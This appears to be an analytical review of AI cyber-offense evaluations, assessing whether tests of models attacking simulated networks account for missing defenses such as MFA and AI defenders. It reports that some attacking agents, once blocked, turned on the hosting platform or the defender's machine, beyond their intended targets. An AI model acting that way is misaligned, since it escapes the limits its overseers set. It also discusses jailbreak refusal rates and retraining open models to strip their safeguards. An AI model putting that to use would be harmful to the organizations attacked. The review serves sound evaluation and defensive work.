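*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US government contractor Booz Allen, comes closest to a login comparison. It tested 18 models, each of which attacked a defended Windows network both with credentials, such as a stolen employee login, and without them. Booz Allen scored the models using the network's own logs.

With credentials, Claude Mythos gained administrator control in every attempt. It was also the only model to succeed without them. About two-thirds of the models reliably gained some initial access to the network without credentials.

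But taking away an agent's password is different from adding a defense. A test of multi-factor authentication (MFA) would give the agent the password in both arms and require a second proof of identity in only one. Booz Allen doesn't say whether its network used MFA. It also combines each model's results with and without credentials into one score, so readers can't calculate how much the credentials helped. The network had defenses in every run, and Booz Allen describes them only in general terms. It also urges the US to quickly build up AI for cyber offense and defense, work it could expect to profit from as a government contractor.

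When Booz Allen told the models to avoid detection, OpenAI's general model refused the task, while a version adapted for cybersecurity accepted it. If testers compare runs with and without defenses but give that instruction only in the defended runs, they could mistake a refusal for a successful defense.

### AI defenders on two small networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made the most direct comparisons with a defense on and off. Their April 2026 paper reports that AI defenders reduced an attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes alias2-mini, one of the two defender models. Three others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied some of the networks. Alias Robotics uses the same figures in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* to promote alias2-mini to governments.

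The first experiments used two simulated networks from MHBench, an open-source collection. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each network for 60 minutes and tried to collect flags. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini. The experiments tested one defender on a single machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with administrator rights over the whole network.

| Defender | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
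|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| On one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| On every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One for the whole network | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

With a defender on only one machine, the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags, so the reported upper limit of 55% is wrong even for these experiments. The paper's scoring also overstates the defenders' success because it counts every flag the attacker missed, including the ten that the attacker never reached in the undefended run. For example, one defender has a 30% success rate for a run in which the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender.

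The zeros are better evidence, because the attacker, network and time limit were the same in both arms. But on the 30-machine network, the defenders got zeros by blocking traffic to all the machines, "rendering every server unreachable." A company could not do that to the web servers its customers use, and the results include no measure of whether ordinary users could still connect. The paper also gives only one result for each combination of network, defender and arrangement. The researchers acknowledge that defenders vary between runs and that single runs are not enough.

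### AI defenders on two larger ranges

CYBER RANGES supplied two more demanding networks: a company network with about 20 machines and a military exercise network with about 15 machines in two organizations. The attacker, again Opus 4.6, started with the addresses of the outward-facing machines. The defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and a 30-minute head start.

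With no defender on the company network, the attacker took over 11 machines in about four hours. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took over six in about 12 hours. Six is 55% of 11, which is probably where the paper's upper limit comes from. But the 11 came from the better of the attacker's two undefended sessions. In the other, it took over six machines, the same number as in the defended run, although crashing workstations had held it back. The defender may therefore have protected fewer machines than the paper suggests. The slowdown looks more substantial, but it also comes from a single defended run, and the attacker still gained control of the domain.

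When alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker again took over 11 machines, in under five hours. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker much sooner than Opus 4.6 did, but it left important passwords unchanged and later locked itself out of its own machine. Alias Robotics praises the model's speed on the small networks and does not mention this defeat.

On the military network, the attacker took over 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was a defender. But the undefended attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions, while the researchers ended the two defended runs after about seven and five hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours and in which the attacker took over three machines.

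Alias2-mini's own actions also contributed little to its success there. It put firewall rules on the wrong machine and monitored a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mainly credit protections that were already in place, including strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. Those limits are the closest thing to an account lockout in any of these studies, but the researchers did not compare runs with and without them.

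In both ranges, the researchers added or removed a defender, not a login system or a perimeter filter. The results therefore measure how well an AI with administrator rights can prepare a network and respond to an intruder, but not how much protection MFA or a WAF would add.

When the defenders in these experiments blocked an attacker from its intended targets, it sometimes attacked the platform that hosted the range or the defender's own machine, so the researchers had to put both off limits in its instructions. Testers should therefore check their containment before switching on a strong defense.

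### Five imitated attacker groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026), by some of the same researchers, reused the two larger ranges to test whether investigators could still identify a hacking group by its methods if it used AI. Opus 4.6 imitated five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. Each imitated group attacked each range twice, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with alias2-mini defending, for a total of 20 runs of about five and a half hours each. The study had no undefended runs of its own and relied on the April ones.

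The attacker took over the following numbers of machines on the company network:

| Imitated group | Opus 4.6 defending | Alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia) | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 (Russia) | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 (China) | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 (Russia) | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 8 | 10 |

On the military network, the attacker took over no machines in nine of the ten runs. In the tenth, it took over two machines after the defender's session had ended.

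Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone decided who won, because the attacker won every run on the company network and none on the military one. However, their labels are inconsistent, since two captured machines count as a win for the attacker on the company network but as a "marginal defense" on the military one.

Opus 4.6 probably limited the damage more than alias2-mini did, even though it rarely prevented a serious intrusion. On the company network, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. The attacker did worse against Opus 4.6 whichever of the five groups it imitated. If the two defenders were equally good, all five comparisons would favor the same one about 6% of the time.

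The June paper attributes the military network's resistance to the barriers between its segments. Those barriers were also present in April's undefended sessions, so this explanation weakens the April paper's claim that an AI defender reduced the attacker's total from 16 machines to none. The June paper also restates the April result as a reduction *by* between 0% and 55%, although the April paper reported a reduction *to* between 0% and 55%. Neither version fits the detailed results, which range from complete prevention to no reduction.

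On the company network, the attacker had the advantage even when both sides used the same model. Opus 4.6 took over at least two machines in every run against itself, despite the defender's head start and administrator access. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues may still be right to argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders will benefit from the same advances.

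### The comparisons side by side

The table also includes Prinos and Brush's study of endpoint protection. They kept Microsoft Defender's automatic response on during every attack and counted what it blocked, so their results can't show how much more an attacker would have achieved without it.

| Study | Control | Attacking models | Results with it off | Results with it on | True paired test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
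| Liu and colleagues, October 2025 | WAF | Seven | None on the same applications; best model solved 7 of 17 other tasks | 0 of 3 tasks for every model | No |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | WAF | Ten | None on the same applications; best model solved 10 of 17 other tasks | 1 of 3 tasks for three models (table) or none (text) | No |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 6 machines | AI defender | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 6 flags in one run | 0 flags in four runs, 4 in two | Yes, but one run per setup |
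| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 30 machines | AI defender | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 of 30 flags in one run | 0 flags in four runs, 18 to 21 in six | Yes, but one run per setup |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, company range | AI defender | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 and 11 machines in two runs | 6 and 11 machines in two runs | Partly; the time varied |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, military range | AI defender | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 machines after about 48 hours | 0 machines in two runs of under 7 hours | No |
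| Balassone and colleagues, company range | AI defender | Claude Opus 4.6 | None of its own | 2 to 12 machines in ten runs | No |
| Balassone and colleagues, military range | AI defender | Claude Opus 4.6 | None of its own | 0 machines in nine runs, 2 in one | No |
| Booz Allen | Defended Windows network | 18 | None | Full control without credentials by one model | No |
| Prinos and Brush | Endpoint protection | NodeZero, an automated attack product | None | Blocks counted in 20 attacks | No |

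Only the two MHBench experiments changed the defense while keeping the rest of the setup the same. They support only the narrow claim that an AI defender with control of every machine can stop Opus 4.6 for an hour, possibly by making the network unusable. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the results for AI defenders. It completed fewer steps of The Last Ones than Claude Mythos Preview, which is itself no longer the newest model, so a current attacker might do considerably better.

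None of these studies compared results with and without MFA, account lockout, single sign-on or risk-based login. *Broken Gates* measured how often browser agents could log in through seven versions of bot defenses, but it had no matching page without a bot defense. AISI recorded what two alerting systems detected on its staging platform, but not whether a response to the alerts would have stopped the agent.

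## What can be claimed about an AI's hacking ability when these defenses were missing?

Without a measurement of how much login systems lower an AI agent's success rate, people have to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company from tests that lacked such defenses. The usual argument, that it could break into a company because it solved the range, needs at least five premises, and Zero Energy provides strong evidence for only the first.

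| Premise | Evidence from Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent can take over a network like this one from its starting position. | Strong, with 12 successes in 12 runs |
| 2. An attacker could reach a similar starting position at a real company. | None, because a router error gave the agents access to internal services |
| 3. The company's internal network is no harder to attack than the range. | Weak, because the range was small and had no cloud identity provider |
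| 4. Nobody would stop the attack in time. | None, because the range had no active defenders |
| 5. The attacker could use the same model without its safeguards. | None, because AISI switched the safeguards off |

The second premise fails because the test had no login or perimeter controls. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds once it reaches an internal network, its overall chance of success can be no higher than its chance of getting in, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. More successful runs from the same starting position would not narrow that range.

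The missing cloud login also weakens the third premise, because an agent that controls the internal Windows network might not have access to the data a company keeps in the cloud.

The fifth premise is partly false today. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving prohibited help), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a persistent attacker can try many times, and the premise may soon be easier to satisfy. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Users can retrain such models to remove their safeguards.

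The conclusion is also ambiguous, since "a company" could mean at least one company, most companies or any company. Much of the disagreement about these tests comes from some people defending one of these claims while others attack a different one.

### Weakly defended companies and stolen passwords

One reply is that many organizations lack the missing defenses, so a test without them is realistic for those organizations. The NCSC's response to Zero Energy supports this. KBY Technologies reports that the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, and that it considers the risk greatest for those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic protections, or its more detailed Cyber Assessment Framework.

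The agency made a similar argument earlier, in its assessment of AI threats up to 2027, where the NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with the threat and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, who blames weaknesses that organizations have "tolerated for far too long" rather than new kinds of attack.

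This is a good argument that some companies are at risk, but that conclusion is narrower than the original one, and none of these statements includes an estimate of how many companies are weak enough. Martin also notes that experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. That is only weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra just two months earlier and victims can take a long time to notice an intrusion.

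Another reply is that attackers often arrive with stolen credentials, so they don't need to defeat the login. There is some evidence for this from the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside organizations' systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of these intrusions used basic means, including exposed credentials. The models therefore didn't need to beat a strong login to enter some real organizations. However, the total leaves out any attempts that failed at better-defended organizations, so it can't show how often a login would have stopped the models.

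The Zero Energy agents also started from a different position than an attacker with a stolen password. The agents could reach the servers that check logins but had no username or password. An attacker with an employee's password may be able to reach only the public login page, and MFA and risk-based login are designed for that situation. The reply is stronger for tests that start with an employee's account, as some of Booz Allen's did.

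Government advice from NCSC New Zealand to "assume that they will be compromised" is not an estimate of how often attackers get into organizations, so it can't supply the evidence missing from the second premise. The advice is sensible for a company deciding whether to monitor its network, because the company should be ready even if break-ins are rare.

### Why a test may understate ability

AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling," and one reason to agree is that the agents worked without human help. Zorz reports that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A criminal group would probably not leave the model to work alone for 15 hours if a few hints from an expert could save most of that time.

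Safety measures can make a test understate an AI's hacking ability even more, because they may give the agent fewer resources than an attacker would. Real attackers can use the internet freely, but AISI restricted its agents' internet access further after the July incident, and the agents in Zero Energy had none.

Results also depend on how well the testers equip the agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, points out that developers have no standard way of equipping agents. One developer may spend weeks improving its agent's tools, while another uses a basic setup and gets a lower score from an equally capable model.

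### Why the two errors do not cancel

Missing defenses make a test too easy, and limited tools and budgets make it too hard, but these two errors may not cancel out.

Suppose an agent that starts inside a range takes it over in 40% of runs, and better tools would raise this to 80%. The agent's real success rate against a similar company is 80% multiplied by its chance of getting in. If it gets in half the time, the real rate is 40%, the same as the test result, because the two errors cancel. If it gets in 5% of the time, the real rate is 4%, a tenth of the test result. If the company has no effective entry controls, the real rate is 80%, twice the test result. Testers who haven't measured entry can't tell which case applies.

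GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so if 100% is wrong as an estimate of its success rate against real companies, it is too high. But the result may understate the model's ability, because the model may also be able to take over harder networks or do the same work faster and more cheaply. The result is therefore "a floor" for what the model can do from the test's starting position, but not for its success rate against companies that an attacker has to enter from outside.

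### How official reports and headlines describe the results

AISI's April statement about Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of a limited claim. AISI wrote that the model was "at least" capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained network access. AISI specifies the kind of target and the starting position, and "at least" allows that the test may have understated the model's ability.

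The December wording is looser. In the introduction to its blog post on Zero Energy, AISI concludes that the models "could successfully compromise a more secure network without human help." AISI means more secure than The Last Ones, which had very few defenses, but a reader could easily think it means more secure than a typical company. The sentence also omits the models' starting position, although AISI explains the router error elsewhere.

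The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as "threat-modelled, security design reviewed." Threat modeling means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Both terms describe the design, but the router error was in the network AISI built. Someone who read only the abstract would overestimate how well the outer part of the network was protected.

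The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* makes more precise claims than its dramatic title suggests. As quoted by KBY Technologies, the agency warned against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today." This leaves open the possibility that AI can reliably compromise some of them. The NCSC also thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. Zero Energy can't confirm this, because nobody was monitoring the network. AISI's exercise on its own staging platform gave mixed evidence, since only one of the two alerting systems flagged anything.

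GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's software in a test with the browser's sandbox switched off. The sandbox is a barrier that limits what a web page's code can do to the computer. Irregular explained that the flaw alone would not fully compromise a normally configured browser, because an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. This caveat is especially useful because readers learn which defense was missing and how that affects the result.

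News headlines vary more. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) at least make clear that the model beat a test. The five hours in Shanklin's headline was the fastest of 12 runs, and the median was about three times as long. The Polish headline *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (Benchmark.pl, 2026) means "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." A reader could reasonably think that a public chatbot had broken into real British systems.

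Caruana (2026), in *Stop saying AI hacked the system*, also objects to reports that AI tools "hacked" organizations, because AI mainly speeds up attacks by finding weaknesses that already exist. He is right that reports should tell readers about the weakness, but human hackers also look for existing weaknesses, so his argument is a poor reason to avoid the word. A headline that leaves out that the target was a simulation is more misleading than one that uses the word "hacked".

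### Is Zero Energy a "hardened target"?

A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or by carrying out new, end-to-end attacks on "hardened targets." AISI's results mainly concern the second route, so how well they support the rating depends on what "hardened" and "end-to-end" mean.

OpenAI's definition lists no required controls. Its lower level, "High," covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets," so the difference between the two levels depends partly on how much hardening is reasonable. Microsoft's highest level also refers to hardened targets. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have "limited consensus" on best practice in security and suggests that they may need to agree on a standard.

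Meta's threshold is more specific. According to the Forum's list, it covers the automated takeover of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment," with "Fully patched, MFA-protected" as examples. Zero Energy does not clearly meet that description because its security updates were at least two months old, it was smaller than most company networks, and AISI's published list of its main protections does not mention MFA.

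A network can reasonably count as hardened without a cloud identity provider, because a company that uses no cloud services can still protect its own machines well. The lack of active defenders is a more serious problem, because the agents could make mistakes and try again for hours. "Hardened but unmonitored" would describe Zero Energy better than "hardened" alone.

The term "end-to-end" is harder to justify. The agents planned and completed a long attack without help, but the router error let them skip the stage where they would have had to break in. They completed an end-to-end attack if it can start from whatever position the testers provide, but Zero Energy did not test one that starts from the public internet. OpenAI doesn't specify the starting point in its definition, so AISI's view is defensible but depends on the broader reading, which allows any starting position.

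OpenAI based its rating on more than Zero Energy. The company first rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, three months before AISI published its results. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks for them. A missing login page does not weaken this evidence, which concerns the condition about unknown flaws.

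Irregular's results on real software are consistent with this but also show a limit. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest group. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets." The 86 successes could support the rating if "hardened" is read loosely, but under a strict reading, the lack of successful attacks on fully hardened targets could count against it.

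This is why the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base such decisions on cumulative evidence from several kinds of test. It lists attacking a hardened target as a strong indicator, along with finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware, planning attacks and gaining greater privileges inside a system. It also recommends stating what an attacker would already need for the attack to work. For Zero Energy, that would include access to the internal network.

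OpenAI seems to follow this approach. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes evaluations "used to inform the assessment" of Critical cybersecurity capabilities, a phrase that leaves the decision to overall judgment. But the Forum doesn't know which combination of evidence is enough, and its members are the companies that apply the thresholds. Overall judgment gives these companies a lot of discretion, so they should explain how much weight they gave each test and which defenses it lacked.

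### When missing defenses do not matter

A developer that only has to decide whether a model needs safeguards can usually ignore the missing defenses. Attackers can choose weaker victims, so the ability to take over poorly defended networks is already a good reason to restrict the model, whether or not it could also break into a well-protected bank.

OpenAI acted on even less certainty in August, when it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the model triggered safety protocols that led to a pause. According to a Korean summary of OpenAI's announcement, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Waiting for a test with realistic MFA would have left the model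 less protected in the meantime.

A test without defenses can even be better for this decision. An agent that fails against a target behind a very strict web application firewall (WAF) might still succeed against most companies. But if it fails from inside an undefended network with good tools and a large budget, adding a login system would not help it succeed.

The missing defenses matter more when the developer decides how strict the safeguards should be, because strict safeguards also hinder people who defend networks. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users. If tests showed that ordinary MFA stopped nearly every attack, OpenAI would have a stronger case for giving more defenders access to that version. The missing defenses also matter a lot to a company deciding whether to buy hardware keys, or an insurer estimating how many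 of its customers an AI could break into.

### A rule for qualified claims

A claim about an AI's hacking ability should be reported with the starting position, which controls were present or absent, which were checked, the budget, and the kind of organization the claim covers. Controls need checking because one with a setup error may protect nothing.

| Part of the claim | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
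|---|---|
| Starting position | A machine connected to the network, without credentials but with accidental access to internal services |
| Controls present | Single sign-on, separate Active Directory forests, endpoint protection and other internal defenses |
| Controls absent | Cloud identity provider, active defenders and Credential Guard |
| Controls checked | The router did not keep the agents out of the internal network as intended; AISI's published summaries do not list checks of the other controls |
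| Budget | Median run of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, with no human help, internet access or model safeguards |
| Organization covered | A small company with similar internal defenses, an intruder already inside and nobody responding to alerts |

A headline can't fit all of this, but it can include the facts that most change its meaning. Benchmark.pl's headline could become "OpenAI model takes over simulated company network in UK test after starting with internal access." The first paragraph could then say that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, typically in about 15 hours, with its safeguards off and no security team watching.

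The same rule applies to sentences that claim too little. Thesis9 writes that the test "says nothing about" whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. This is too cautious about damage, because an intruder with administrator control of a company's research systems could normally copy or delete the data on them. A better version would be: "Starting with access to internal services, GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrator control of the research systems in all 12 runs, despite automated endpoint protection. An intruder with that control could do serious damage at a company with similar defenses, but the test does not show whether the model could get in from outside or whether a security team would stop it."
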